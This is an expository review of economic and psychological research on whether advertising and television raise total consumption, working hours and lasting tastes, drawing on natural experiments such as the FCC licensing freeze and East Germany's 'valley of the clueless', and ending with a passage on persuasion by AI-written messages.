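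Cowling and Poolsombat estimated the elasticity of working hours with respect to advertising at 0.124 for American men's weekly hours, 0.171 for women's and 0.263 for manufacturing workers' yearly hours. Real advertising per person was almost four times as high in the 1990s as in the 1940s. If the estimates are right, this growth made men's weekly hours about 18% higher, and manufacturing workers' yearly hours about 43% higher, than they would otherwise have been.

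These effects are very large, and other explanations are possible. In 2001 the average American worker worked 1,979 hours, about 500 more than the average German. Edward Prescott attributed such differences to higher taxes in Europe, while Alberto Alesina and two colleagues attributed them to unions and labor regulation. Cowling and Poolsombat accounted for taxes and still found that advertising mattered, but in a study of one country, it is hard to separate the effect of advertising from that of everything else that changed over the same decades.

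Juliet Schor argued that American employers make people work longer than they would like. If so, we might expect people to save some of the extra income, since they hadn't planned to earn it. But American households' saving fell from about 8.5% of disposable income in the 1950s to about 5% by the late 1990s. This fits better with the work-and-spend account, in which people spend the extra income, although saving can fall for many reasons.

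Fraser and Paton (2003), in *Does advertising increase labour supply?*, found a similar relationship in Britain between 1952 and 1997. Men and women both worked longer hours when there was more advertising, and causality tests indicated that advertising affected hours but not the reverse. This evidence is useful because the link with hours isn't directly explained by firms setting their advertising budgets as a share of sales. But the tests again depend on timing, and commercial television spread through Britain during the same period, as did many other changes in how people lived and worked.

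There is also evidence against the idea that Britons worked long hours because they wanted more goods. Mark Stewart and Joanna Swaffield found in 1997 that over a third of male British employees would have preferred to work fewer hours at their current hourly wage. For these men, at least, a better explanation is employers' demands or fear of losing their jobs.

### Advertising and life satisfaction

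In Molinari and Turino's model, advertising works by making people dissatisfied with what they have. In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (2019), Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues looked for signs of this in surveys of about 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. The surveys asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives on a four-point scale. The researchers compared the answers with each country's advertising spending in earlier years, controlling for lasting differences between countries, changes common to all of them, personal circumstances, unemployment and GDP.

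When a country's advertising rose, its people's satisfaction tended to fall over the next few years. Michel and colleagues estimate that doubling advertising would reduce satisfaction by about 3%, or 0.09 points, roughly half the difference in satisfaction associated with being married. This estimate is an approximation that works best for small changes. Their coefficient is −0.097 on the natural logarithm of advertising, and a doubling raises the logarithm by 0.69, so the implied fall is closer to 0.07 points.

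They also checked whether unhappier countries go on to advertise more, and found no sign that they do. But they say their results do not allow a strict causal interpretation. Although the survey is huge, everyone in a country has the same figure for national advertising in a given year, so the comparison rests on the histories of 27 countries. A separate event, such as a credit boom, could also increase advertising first and leave people anxious about their debts later.

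When Michel and colleagues separated advertising by type, only newspaper and magazine advertising had large and statistically significant negative effects on satisfaction. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of how advertising creates wants, because if images of an enviable life made people discontented, we would expect television advertising to do so too. Even if advertising does reduce satisfaction, that wouldn't show that people respond by working or buying more, since they may simply find it unpleasant.

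### Digital advertising

Digital advertising might affect total consumption differently from older kinds because it can target individuals. PPC Land's *Digital advertising is quietly reshaping the U.S. economy* describes an analysis by the economists Ricardo Marto and Hoang Le, who found that digital advertising now accounts for about 65% of American advertising spending. But they also found that total advertising has stayed between 1.3% and 2% of GDP. Digital advertising has therefore largely replaced older kinds, and there has been no surge in total spending whose effects researchers could try to measure.

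Recent economic research has relied heavily on theoretical models, which reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. *You Will* (Greenwood, Ma and Yorukoglu, 2024) assumes that advertisements inform buyers and pay for free media. In its model, digital advertising wastes less effort because it reaches people who might want the product, and the paper concludes that digital advertising has made consumers significantly better off. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that some users think digital advertisements are more informative than they are. In this model, those users become too optimistic about the products, and people are worse off when a platform is funded by advertising rather than subscriptions. Both models concern what buyers know or believe, so neither can show whether digital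 advertising makes people want to consume more.

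## What changed when television first reached people?

Most studies of advertising compare people who see a little more of it with people who see a little less. Nearly everyone in these studies has already seen thousands of advertisements. Because of diminishing returns, these comparisons may understate advertising's total effect.

The arrival of television lets researchers compare heavy exposure with none. Television reached some places years before others, sometimes because of an accident of law or geography, which economists call a natural experiment. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) reports that more than ten years separated the first cities in the United States to get television from the last. But television brought dramas, comedies and news along with the commercials, and took up time that people used to spend on other things, so a study of its arrival measures the combined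 effect of all these changes.

### American shops during the licensing freeze

Television came first to larger and richer American cities, so simply comparing early and late cities would mix the effects of television with those of wealth. But from 1948 to 1952, the Federal Communications Commission froze licensing of new stations while it dealt with technical problems in allocating frequencies. Many places that would otherwise have gained a station had to wait for years.

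In *Television and American consumerism*, Kim (2022) used this delay to compare retail sales in counties with and without television. Total sales grew 3 to 4% more in the counties that had it, and cars accounted for a third of the difference. Television advertising increased sales growth only for durable goods, which last for years. Kim connects this with conspicuous consumption, or buying things to display status.

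This is some of the best evidence for Galbraith's view that advertising makes people want more. But a county's retail sales can rise without anyone consuming more. Suppose two neighboring counties each have retail sales of $100 million, and only one gets television. If commercials for local dealers persuade its residents to buy $1.5 million of goods locally instead of in the other county, it ends up about 3% ahead, although total sales are the same. Retail sales also leave out much household spending, such as rent and cinema tickets. If people stayed in to watch television and put the ticket money toward a refrigerator, retail sales would rise but total consumption would not. Purchases of television sets would also add to the difference, unless the sales figures exclude them.

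Households may also have bought the same goods earlier. If 1,000 households each replace their car every five years, dealers sell 200 cars a year. If television persuades every household to replace its next car three months early, dealers sell 250 in the first year and then go back to 200. This would explain why only sales of durable goods rose, since people can buy a car early much more easily than bread. The explanation is less convincing the longer sales stayed high, and the freeze lasted four years.

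Kim also found that highway construction and birthrates rose when television arrived, and links the rise in births to the suburban families in television comedies. That may be right, but road building and births also increase as suburbs grow, and suburban families would have needed cars with or without television.

### Borrowing and working

If households did buy more, they may have borrowed or worked more to pay for it. In *The Role of Television in Household Debt*, Baker and George (2011) compared American households that gained television early in the 1950s with those that gained it later. Households with early access were more likely to borrow for household goods and to be in debt. They owed more for durable goods, which fits Kim's results, but their total debt apart from mortgages was no higher, perhaps because they borrowed less for other purposes. Baker and George also found suggestive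 evidence that people worked more, as the work-and-spend account predicts.

Television may also make people work less, because it makes staying at home more enjoyable. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025) describes a study by George Fenton and Felix Koenig of how the spread of television affected work in the United States. They found that better entertainment at home led some people who were already close to retiring to choose leisure over work. The two findings are compatible, since a young family might work extra hours to pay for a car while an older neighbor retires a year early. But the effect of television on total consumption is a poor measure of the effect of commercials, because the programs could reduce people's desire to earn while the commercials increased their desire to spend.

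### The valley of the clueless

In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (2016), Bursztyn and Cantoni studied communist East Germany, where access to West German television advertising depended on geography rather than on whom advertisers targeted. East German television had no advertising until shortly before the country united with West Germany in October 1990. Most East Germans could also receive West German channels, which the authorities mostly tolerated. But about a tenth of the population lived too far from the transmitters or behind hills that blocked the signal. Many of them lived around Dresden, in an area that became known as the "valley of the clueless".

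To determine who had access to Western television, Bursztyn and Cantoni calculated the signal strength for every square kilometer of East Germany, using the height, power and frequency of each Western antenna and the shape of the land. They then averaged the results for each municipality. They measured strength in decibels; all the values were negative, and values closer to zero meant a stronger signal. The picture is good above a certain signal strength but disappears a little below it.

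Viewing of Western television fell abruptly as the signal weakened. In a 1985 survey of young people, fewer than 2% of respondents in the district of Cottbus, where the signal averaged −75.9 decibels, never watched it, compared with 68% in the district of Dresden, where the signal averaged −86.3 decibels. Bursztyn and Cantoni therefore set the cutoff at −86.8 decibels, the average in the city of Dresden, and counted every municipality at or below that level as having had no access.

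This natural experiment largely avoids the problem of reverse causation. East Germans could not buy the products that West German companies advertised, so expected sales in Leipzig or Dresden had no influence on the commercials. East Germans also had little chance to move somewhere with better reception, since housing was scarce and only about 2.5% of them moved each year. The districts with and without access had similar retail sales and savings in 1955, before Western television was popular, and again in 1990.

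Bursztyn and Cantoni then examined what 9,305 East German households spent in 1993, about three years after all of them gained access to Western shops and channels. Households in areas that had received Western television before reunification spent 0.8% less in total than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5% to +1.8%, so the study found no detectable effect on total consumption. It also found no detectable difference in how many households saved money or paid interest on consumer credit.

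That estimate compares households with the same income, so it would miss people who worked longer and earned more in order to buy more. But incomes in the areas with Western television were about 1% lower, not higher, with an interval from roughly −4.7% to +2.6%. Still, many East Germans lost their jobs after reunification, so people who wanted to earn more may not have been able to. Bursztyn and Cantoni acknowledge that households may have been unable to adjust their spending, or that an effect may have already disappeared by 1993.

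They did find a difference in what people bought. For each extra minute a day that West German television had advertised a type of product during the 1980s, households that could have seen the commercials spent about 1.5% more on it, relative to products with no advertising. The last column of the table multiplies each product's minutes by this estimate.

| Type of product | Advertising per day, 1980s | Share of household spending, 1993 | Implied relative increase |
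|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drinks | 6 min 49 s | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Body and mouth care | 2 min 52 s | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Cleaning and washing | 1 min 46 s | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Cars and accessories | 28 s | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| Clothes and textiles | 8 s | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| Products with no advertising | none | 24.1% | 0% |

These are differences between products. They mean that households with Western television divided their money differently among types of product, not that they spent 10.5% more on food than households without it. Spending on products with no advertising was almost 9% lower in the areas with Western television, although that difference was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that those households spent only slightly more on food and less on most other things.

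The evidence for this shift has some weaknesses. It depends on only eleven types of product, and food and drinks made up over 40% of advertising time. Anything else that made people around Dresden spend less of their money on food could therefore look like an effect of advertising. When Bursztyn and Cantoni left food out, the estimate was a quarter larger but no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they compared only municipalities within ten decibels of the dividing line. They explain that many people just above the line had poor reception and rarely watched Western television, so the comparison was between people who had no Western television and people who had very little. This is plausible, but the result then depends on comparing places that are further apart. When they also allowed for distance from the West German border, the estimate fell only slightly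 but became less certain.

By 1998 the estimated effect was about 0.2% per minute, a seventh of its earlier size and indistinguishable from zero. The influence of the old commercials may have worn off, or people around Dresden may have acquired the same tastes after watching the same commercials as everyone else from December 1990 onward. Household spending alone cannot show which group changed.

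### What people said they wanted

Spending records also cannot show whether people wanted different things or just knew more about Western products. In *Clueless?*, an early draft of their study, Bursztyn and Cantoni (2009) used more direct evidence from a survey of 1,029 East Germans in April 1990. The old economy still existed then, so respondents' answers did not depend on what they had been able to buy in Western shops.

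The interviewers asked which goals in life were important. People in the district of Dresden were 16 percentage points less likely to value "buying everything you want", about 10 points less likely to value modern electronics and 7 points less likely to value having a car. But they were 14 points more likely to value being at the top in their job, so they did not lack ambition. These answers are close to a direct measure of wants, and they suggest that Western television made people more interested in possessions.

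The finding is also fragile. It rests on a comparison between one district, Dresden, and the rest of the country. Only about 110 respondents lived in Dresden, and the district may have differed from other places in ways unrelated to television. When Bursztyn and Cantoni added two northeastern districts where some people lacked Western television, the difference for "buying everything you want" fell to 11 points, and the difference for cars was no longer significant. Many people in the added districts could watch Western television, which may explain the weaker results. The draft was marked preliminary, and the published article does not include the survey.

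Similarly, Walter Hyll and Lutz Schneider found in 2013 that East Germans with access to Western television had higher material aspirations under communist rule, according to *The effect of Western TV on crime* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2017). People may therefore have wanted more without later spending more. Income and willingness to borrow limit a household's total spending, so a stronger desire for goods can lead to frustration or a different choice of goods.

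### Why did American sales rise but not East German spending?

Kim's difference of 3 to 4% lies outside Bursztyn and Cantoni's confidence interval for total consumption in East Germany, but the two studies measured different things. Kim measured retail sales while only some counties had television. Bursztyn and Cantoni measured all household spending about three years after the difference in access had ended. A temporary rush to buy cars would appear in the first study and could be over by the time of the second.

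West German television also carried less advertising than American television, which depended on it. The main West German public channel showed less than 20 minutes of commercials a day, mostly between 7 and 8 p.m., because the law restricted them. Less than half a minute a day was for cars and car accessories. American viewers could also buy the products immediately, while East Germans had to wait until 1990, by which time they may have forgotten most of what they had seen.

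Rough calculations from brand data suggest that advertising as a whole raises total consumption by about 1%. The results, including those of the German study, are consistent with that. But an effect on total consumption as large as the difference in retail sales that Kim found is hard to reconcile with the German study, unless most of the effect disappears within a few years.

### Television and the first cigarette

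Television's effect on smoking could last because smoking is addictive. Thomas studied this effect in *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?* (2019), using the same delays in television's arrival in America. Cigarettes appeared often on early television. A 1948 commercial showed a woman dancing in a cigarette-pack costume, and the host Arthur Godfrey chain-smoked his sponsor's Chesterfields on the air.

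Thomas used national health surveys that asked people whether they had ever smoked 100 cigarettes. From each person's age and city, he worked out how old they had been when television arrived. By the mid-1960s, all the cities had had television for a decade or more and, unsurprisingly, the overall share of smokers was almost the same everywhere, at 60% in the cities that got television first and 58% in those that got it last. The useful comparison is between people of the same age in different cities, some of whom got television as teenagers and others as adults.

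Thomas estimates that television raised the share of smokers in the population by 5 to 15 percentage points and created about 11 million additional smokers between 1946 and 1970. If about 60% of people became smokers with television, 45% to 55% would have done so without it. The effect was largest among people who were 16 to 21 when television arrived, and much of it came within a couple of years.

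This is far larger than most estimates of what advertising bans achieve. Saffer and Chaloupka, for example, found that comprehensive bans reduce tobacco consumption by about 6%. The difference may be partly because a ban comes after people have learned to smoke from advertisements, films and one another, and removing the advertisements does not undo that. The arrival of television, by contrast, may have helped to spread the habit.

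Thomas's estimate may also be too high as a measure of advertising. Many young men of the most affected generation served in the Second World War or in Korea, where cigarettes were easy to get, and the effect of service is hard to separate from the effect of age. More importantly, the study cannot distinguish the effect of commercials from that of programs. A teenager who took up smoking after watching Godfrey may have been responding to the sponsor's message, or may have wanted to be like a star who smoked.

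### What the stories changed

Programs can also affect wants that have little to do with products. Friehe and colleagues explain that West German television often showed rich people surrounded by luxury, while East German television focused on ordinary families with average incomes and many children. The American series *Dallas* was popular in East Germany. In one survey of people who had left for the West, 40% of the women and 21% of the men had watched it regularly.

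These differences seem to have affected more than shopping. Friehe and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Peter Bönisch and Walter Hyll, which found that people in areas with Western television had fewer children. Another study found that Western television influenced East Germans' beliefs about whether success depended on effort or luck. In their own study, Friehe and colleagues found that after reunification, areas that had received Western television had less theft and violent crime but more fraud. The lower theft rate is evidence against the idea that envy of people on television drives viewers to steal.

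The best-known study of stories and family size comes from Brazil, where soap operas typically portrayed small families. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea reported in 2012 that women had fewer children in areas that could receive Globo, the network that made most of these programs. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents in those areas were also more likely to name their children after characters, which suggests that the soap operas themselves influenced viewers, not just having a television.

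Something other than television may explain part of the decline in births. Chadi and Hoffmann, in *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), note that political favoritism affected how television spread in Brazil. If well-connected areas also got better schools and clinics, women there might have had fewer children anyway. Parents who named children after soap opera characters were clearly paying attention to the shows, but the names don't show that the shows led people to have smaller families.

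Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found in 2009 that the arrival of cable television in Indian villages was followed by greater autonomy for women, less acceptance of domestic violence, a weaker preference for sons and fewer births. They followed the same people for three years, which rules out lasting differences between villages as an explanation, but the villages that gained cable may already have been changing faster. Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones later reanalyzed the data and questioned how firmly it supports the conclusions. People who watch programs about city life may also learn which answers about violence and sons an educated interviewer approves of. Births are harder to misreport, but a fall over three years may partly reflect women postponing children.

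Birthrates rose when television arrived in the United States, where comedies showed cheerful suburban families, and fell when it arrived in Brazil, where soap operas showed small families. This is what we would expect if viewers imitated the families they saw. If television reduced births simply by keeping people occupied in the evening, birthrates should have fallen in both countries. The contrast is only suggestive, however, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

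### More channels in West Germany

Chadi and Hoffmann's own study concerns people who already had television. Until the 1980s West Germany had only public channels. When commercial channels appeared, most households could not receive them by cable or satellite, and only a few powerful transmitters had a spare frequency. In 1988 some of these frequencies went to commercial channels, so millions of people could suddenly watch them with an ordinary antenna while people elsewhere could not. The most successful channel offered light entertainment such as the American series *Knight Rider*.

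People in the area of the most powerful transmitter watched about 1.6 hours more television a week, on top of the 20 or so they already watched, and did less housework. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their health did not suffer. Michel and colleagues, by contrast, found that satisfaction falls when a country's advertising rises. Perhaps people enjoy the programs more than they dislike the commercials.

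The effect is surprisingly large. In German studies, losing a job reduces life satisfaction by 0.5 to 1 point, so an extra hour and a half of television would make up for roughly 30 to 60% of that loss. The main result also depends on a single transmitter, so anything else that made people in that area happier in 1989 would be mistaken for an effect of television.

Spending records show that between 1988 and 1993, households that could receive commercial television also increased their spending on skin and body care more than other households did. Chadi and Hoffmann suggest that viewers had become more aware of their health. But body care was also one of the most heavily advertised types of product on West German television, and East Germans who could watch those broadcasts spent relatively more on it. The commercials may therefore have had some effect in both places, although Chadi and Hoffmann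 see no relevant difference between the commercials on public and private channels.

### Advertisements compete, but stories can agree

Television's arrival changed what people bought more clearly than how much they bought. Its stories may have changed people's lives more than its commercials did, since having fewer children is a much bigger decision than buying more shampoo. But no study has measured the two effects on the same scale, and the evidence on family size comes from different countries than the evidence on purchases, often with weaker comparisons. It is also unclear how much of the change was in what people wanted. A woman who sees small families on television may come to want fewer children, or she may already want fewer and learn that her neighbors would accept that choice.

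If stories do have more influence, one reason may be that different stories often encourage the same choices. A commercial for one car competes with commercials for other cars and for everything else a household could buy. Hayek relied on this competition when he argued that no producer could determine what people want. Brazilian soap operas competed for viewers too, but one network made most of them. They showed similar small families night after night, and no one paid for advertisements promoting large families.

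## How long do changed tastes last?

By 1998, the effect of Western commercials on what East Germans bought had almost vanished. Most advertising seems to lose its effect much sooner, within a year. But people may still buy the brands and cook the foods of a place they left twenty years ago.

### How advertising wears off

Economists usually describe the fading with an equation for the stock of goodwill:

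goodwill this month = λ × goodwill last month + advertising this month

The number λ (lambda) is the share of goodwill that remains from one month to the next. Suppose λ is 0.7 and a coffee brand sells 100 extra packs in the only month it advertises. It sells 70 extra packs the next month, 49 the month after, and so on. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 333 extra packs.

| Month | Extra packs sold that month | Share of the total effect so far |
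|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 51% |
| 3 | 49 | 66% |
| 6 | 17 | 88% |
| 9 | 6 | 96% |
| 12 | 2 | 99% |

Researchers often measure duration as the time it takes for 90% of the total effect to arrive. *Advertising Response (Effectiveness)*, a set of teaching notes, gives a formula for any share p:

duration = log(1 − p) ÷ log(λ)

For the coffee brand, the 90% duration is about six and a half months.

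Early estimates of duration depended heavily on how often researchers measured sales. In 1976 Darral Clarke reviewed the published studies and concluded that those using annual data overestimated how long advertising's effects last. Bass and Leone (1983), in *Temporal Aggregation, the Data Interval Bias, and Empirical Estimation of Bimonthly Relations*, offered a theoretical explanation for why the estimates vary with the length of the measurement interval.

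Part of the problem is arithmetic. If the coffee brand advertises in December, 70% of the effect falls in the next calendar year, even though most of it is over by spring. If the brand advertises evenly through the year, about 19% does. A researcher with only annual totals would see the effect carry over from year to year at a rate of about 0.23. Using that rate in the formula gives a 90% duration of 19 months, three times the true figure. Regressions on real data can be even further off, because last year's sales help predict this year's for many reasons besides advertising.

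After correcting for this bias, Leone (1995) concluded in *Generalizing What Is Known About Temporal Aggregation and Advertising Carryover* that advertising's effect typically lasts six to nine months. If that means the 90% duration, the monthly λ is about 0.68 to 0.77. This fits Clarke's own survey, which Ashley and colleagues cited as evidence that 95 to 100% of the sales response comes within a year. *Optimal Data Interval for Estimating Advertising Response* shows that, at least in the standard kind of model, measuring very frequently doesn't cause the separate bias that some researchers had worried about.

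These figures cast some doubt on Molinari and Turino's model of the American economy, in which goodwill fades by only 16% a quarter. At that rate, an advertisement takes more than three years to have 90% of its effect, about five times as long as Leone's estimate.

However, the goodwill equation can't reveal a permanent effect, because it assumes that every effect shrinks toward zero. Suppose five of the coffee brand's 100 extra sales a month never went away, perhaps because a few people had come to prefer its coffee. Over ten years, those sales would add up to 600 packs, nearly twice the 333 in the example. But five packs a month would be almost impossible to distinguish from normal variation in a brand's sales, and most advertising trials stop within four weeks. The research therefore shows that most of the measurable effect disappears within a year, but it doesn't rule out permanent changes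 in some people's tastes.

### Brands that people take with them

People who move provide a better test of lasting tastes. When a family moves to another part of the United States, its prices, shops and advertisements change to those its new neighbors have had all along. If the family still buys differently from those neighbors, the difference probably comes from its past.

*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) studied packaged goods by combining people's purchases with histories of where they had lived. It found that when people move, about 60% of the gap in brand choices between their old and new regions closes immediately. The remaining 40% takes more than twenty years to shrink by half.

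Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of the market in one region and 20% in another. When people move from the first region to the second, the brand's share of their coffee purchases would drop immediately from 60% to 36%. Twenty years later, it would still be at least 28%.

The immediate drop suggests that most regional differences in what people buy depend on current availability, prices and advertising. But the remaining differences last a long time. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares and make it much harder for new brands to enter a market.

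It is unclear how much advertising contributed to these attachments. Someone who grew up with a coffee brand has usually seen its commercials and drunk its coffee for years. The effect of commercials on sales mostly fades within months, so years of drinking the coffee are more likely to explain a preference that lasts for decades, although the commercials may have prompted the first purchase. The preference may also be weak. Shoppers give up little by choosing a familiar coffee over a similar one, and some may pick up their usual pack without thinking.

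### Food tastes that cost calories

Migrants within India give up calories to keep eating the foods they preferred before they moved. *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2016) compares households in which the husband or wife had moved from another state with neighbors in the same village or city block, who faced much the same prices. It uses surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that covered about 240,000 households and 169 kinds of food.

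The migrants shopped more like people in their home state than their neighbors did. They also got 1.6% fewer calories on average for the same spending on food. Where their home state's typical diet was an expensive way to get calories, migrants consumed 3.2% fewer calories than their neighbors. The gap grew to 7.2% when both husband and wife were migrants, and was still 5.3% among such couples who were already at least 500 calories per person per day short of the recommended amount. But the quarter of migrants whose home foods were the best value got about 2% more calories than their neighbors.

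This is stronger evidence of a want than a change in sales, because hungry people gave up food to satisfy it. Even in the Bengal famine of 1943, when between 1.5 and 4 million people died, the authorities had little success in persuading people to eat wheat and millet at home instead of rice, according to a report on the famine. They sent large supplies of both grains to Bengal, and wheat deteriorated in grain stores for lack of demand.

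Atkin considers whether migrants simply didn't know about the local foods or how to cook them. Several findings count against this:

- The loss was larger, not smaller, in households headed by someone who could read.
- Migrants did move away from their home foods where these were most expensive, so they seem to have known about the alternatives, but they adapted only partly.
- In places where the home diet was expensive, the loss was 3.3% if only the husband had migrated and 1.9% if only the wife had. If ignorance were the cause, the wife's background should matter more, since women usually bought and cooked the food.

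The tastes weakened with time. Among households that had migrated at least twenty years earlier, the average loss of calories disappeared. But those who lived where their home foods were expensive still consumed 1.7% fewer calories than their neighbors, about half the loss for all migrants in such places. The surveys did not follow the same people over time, and migrants who never got used to the local food may have been more likely to go home. If so, tastes last longer than these figures suggest.

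Living with someone who shares a taste may help preserve it. By Atkin's measure, the resemblance to the home state's diet was about five times as strong when both spouses were migrants as when only one was. If each household averaged the two spouses' tastes, we would expect the resemblance to be twice as strong. But in most households with one migrant spouse, the migrant was the wife, and Atkin argues that husbands had more say in what the family ate, which could explain some of the difference.

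### Childhood

Diets differ greatly across regions of India. In 1987–88, households in West Bengal spent 48% of their food budget on rice and 5% on wheat, while those in Rajasthan spent 1% on rice and 30% on wheat, despite similar prices. If West Bengal's households had divided their spending on the two grains as Rajasthan's did, they would have got 23% more calories.

Atkin (2013), in *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India*, attributes such differences to what people ate as children. Rice grows well in the wet Ganges delta, so it was cheap there, and parents fed it to their children, who grew up to prefer it and fed it to their own. As this account predicts, people had less taste for foods that had been relatively expensive in their region, even at the same current prices.

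That result shows that past eating affects present tastes, but it doesn't show that childhood is the crucial period, since adults also ate more of whatever was cheap. For evidence on children, Atkin relies on research in psychology and nutrition. Young children tend to fear new foods until they have had repeated chances to eat them. In one experiment, what mothers ate during pregnancy and breastfeeding affected which flavors their children later liked. Studies that followed children into adulthood found that their food preferences persisted.

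The evidence is less certain about how long an inherited taste survives a move. In an early version of the paper, Atkin reported that migrants' loss of calories did not disappear until two generations after migration. His later study found no average loss among people who had migrated at least twenty years earlier.

The effect of starting young is also hard to separate from the effect of repetition. A forty-year-old who has eaten rice since childhood has eaten thousands more bowls of it than someone who first tried it at thirty. The famine report recommended offering other grains in school meals because children are more flexible than adults and might keep the preference. Thomas found that television's effect on smoking was largest among people aged 16 to 21, which also suggests that age matters, although many people had their first cigarette at that age anyway. In the food studies, children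 acquired their tastes by eating, so the results do not show that a child who only sees advertisements for a food will want it for life.

### Paying people to go to the gym

Migrants and children acquired their tastes over many years. Some researchers have tried to create a habit within weeks. They paid people to do something, then checked whether they kept doing it after the payments stopped.

*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports two such trials with university students. In the first, at the University of Chicago, all 120 students received a leaflet about the benefits of exercise. A third got nothing more. Another third received $25 for going to the gym once, and the rest received the $25 plus $100 for eight more visits over the next four weeks.

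In the second trial, at the University of California, San Diego, every student received $175 for attending three meetings, regardless of how many gym visits they were required to make. Equal payment let the researchers rule out extra money, rather than extra exercise, as the cause of the result. The table shows average visits per week.

| | Before | After the required visits ended |
|---|---|---|
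| Chicago, leaflet only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Chicago, eight more visits | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| San Diego, leaflet only | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

A message or a first visit had little effect compared with eight visits. The increase in attendance showed no sign of fading during follow-up, which lasted seven weeks in Chicago and thirteen in San Diego. It came entirely from students who had not been going regularly, about half of whom now went at least once a week. In Chicago, 13 of the 40 students who had to make the extra visits increased their attendance by more than one visit a week, compared with one of the 40 who got only the leaflet. We would expect this if the habit, like the coffee drinker's, has a tipping point and the payments pushed some people past it.

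*Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2014) describes a later trial with less encouraging results. Acland and Levy paid Berkeley students and staff who did not already exercise regularly $100 to go to the gym twice a week for four weeks. They reported that in the eight weeks afterward, participants went 0.19 times a week more than the control group, or about one extra visit every five weeks. After the winter break, when hardly anyone went, there was no statistically significant difference between the groups. If participants had learned that they enjoyed exercise, or had made friends at the gym, we might expect the effect to survive a four-week interruption.

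Even the small increase is in doubt. *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* argues that Acland and Levy misreported some of their estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed.

Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes another trial, in which researchers offered new gym members gift cards worth $30 or $60 for nine visits in six weeks. The 836 participants expected to go three times a week. They averaged two visits in the first week and only one a week after eight weeks, whether or not they had an incentive. Because the rewards barely increased attendance, the trial can't show whether extra visits create a habit, though it does show that people who want to exercise often fail to keep it up.

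A month of payments can give some people a habit that lasts at least a few months. But the best result comes from only two groups of students, and later trials have not matched it.

### Energy reports and phones

Repeated messages can have longer-lasting effects. In 2014, Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers reported on letters that compared American households' energy use with their neighbors'. After the first letters, people cut their energy use but soon slipped back, then cut it again when the next letter arrived. These swings became smaller over time. When the letters stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year.

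At that rate, half of the savings would disappear in three to seven years, compared with about two months for half of the coffee campaign's effect. People may have acquired habits such as turning off lights. Some may also have bought more efficient appliances, which keep saving energy even if the owner's wants haven't changed. And unlike with brand choice, no rival company was sending letters urging people to use more energy.

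Researchers studying phone use have tried to weaken a habit instead of creating one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave people incentives to use social media less, and they continued to use it less after the incentives ended. This suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

Allcott and colleagues also let people set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. A limit can work without changing what people want, because it helps them avoid something they expect to be tempted to do. Using a model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. So a lasting increase in people's use of a product may come partly from their continuing to use it more than they want to.

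They also found evidence that people pay little attention to how habits form, which counts against the foresight that the theory of rational addiction assumes.

### What makes a change last

Repeated consumption has the best experimental support as a cause of lasting change. In Charness and Gneezy's trials, students who had to go to the gym eight times changed their behavior much more than those who got a leaflet or had to go once. Repetition can build skill, make an activity familiar or turn it into part of a routine. Repeating a message also seems to make its effect last, as with the energy letters, but those people too may have kept saving energy because they had practiced doing so.

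The effects of early age and social support are harder to separate, because both usually accompany repetition. A child who eats rice every day does so for years, in a family that also eats it. Migrant couples may keep their home diet longer than mixed couples, but both partners in a migrant couple also grew up with that diet. No study here varies one of these conditions while holding the others fixed.

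Physical dependence can keep people doing something even when they dislike it and the people around them disapprove. This may be why Saad and colleagues found that advertising bans affect whether people start smoking but not whether they quit.

Advertising is most likely to have a lasting effect when it gets people to start a behavior that sustains itself. A detergent commercial may win a few extra sales and lose its effect within the year, while an equally persuasive cigarette commercial may start a habit that lasts for decades. Researchers would miss this kind of lasting effect if they checked only whether people still remembered or believed a message from an advertisement or AI system.

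## Does AI persuade people to buy or believe more than advertisements do?

Unlike a poster, a commercial or a letter, a chatbot can reply. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write ordinary advertisements and adapt them to the reader. In field tests, advertisements written with AI have not clearly outperformed others. Conversations with AI have had much larger effects, but mainly on what people believe or which option they pick. Most of the effect on beliefs fades within months.

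### Advertisements written with AI

Advertisers tried to match their messages to people's personalities before language models could write advertisements. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues reported that people responded more to Facebook advertisements that suited their personality. Critics objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random.

Meta's tool for comparing versions of an advertisement has the same problem. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues explain in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026) that the tool splits the audience into separate groups, but Meta's software then shows the advertisement mainly to people in each group who are predicted to respond. If the software is better at finding people likely to click on one version, that version will get more clicks even if both are equally persuasive.

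Language models make it cheap to tailor messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a 2024 paper by Matz and others, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They also said they would give slightly more money to politicians who used such messages. A reader one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician with liberal messages.

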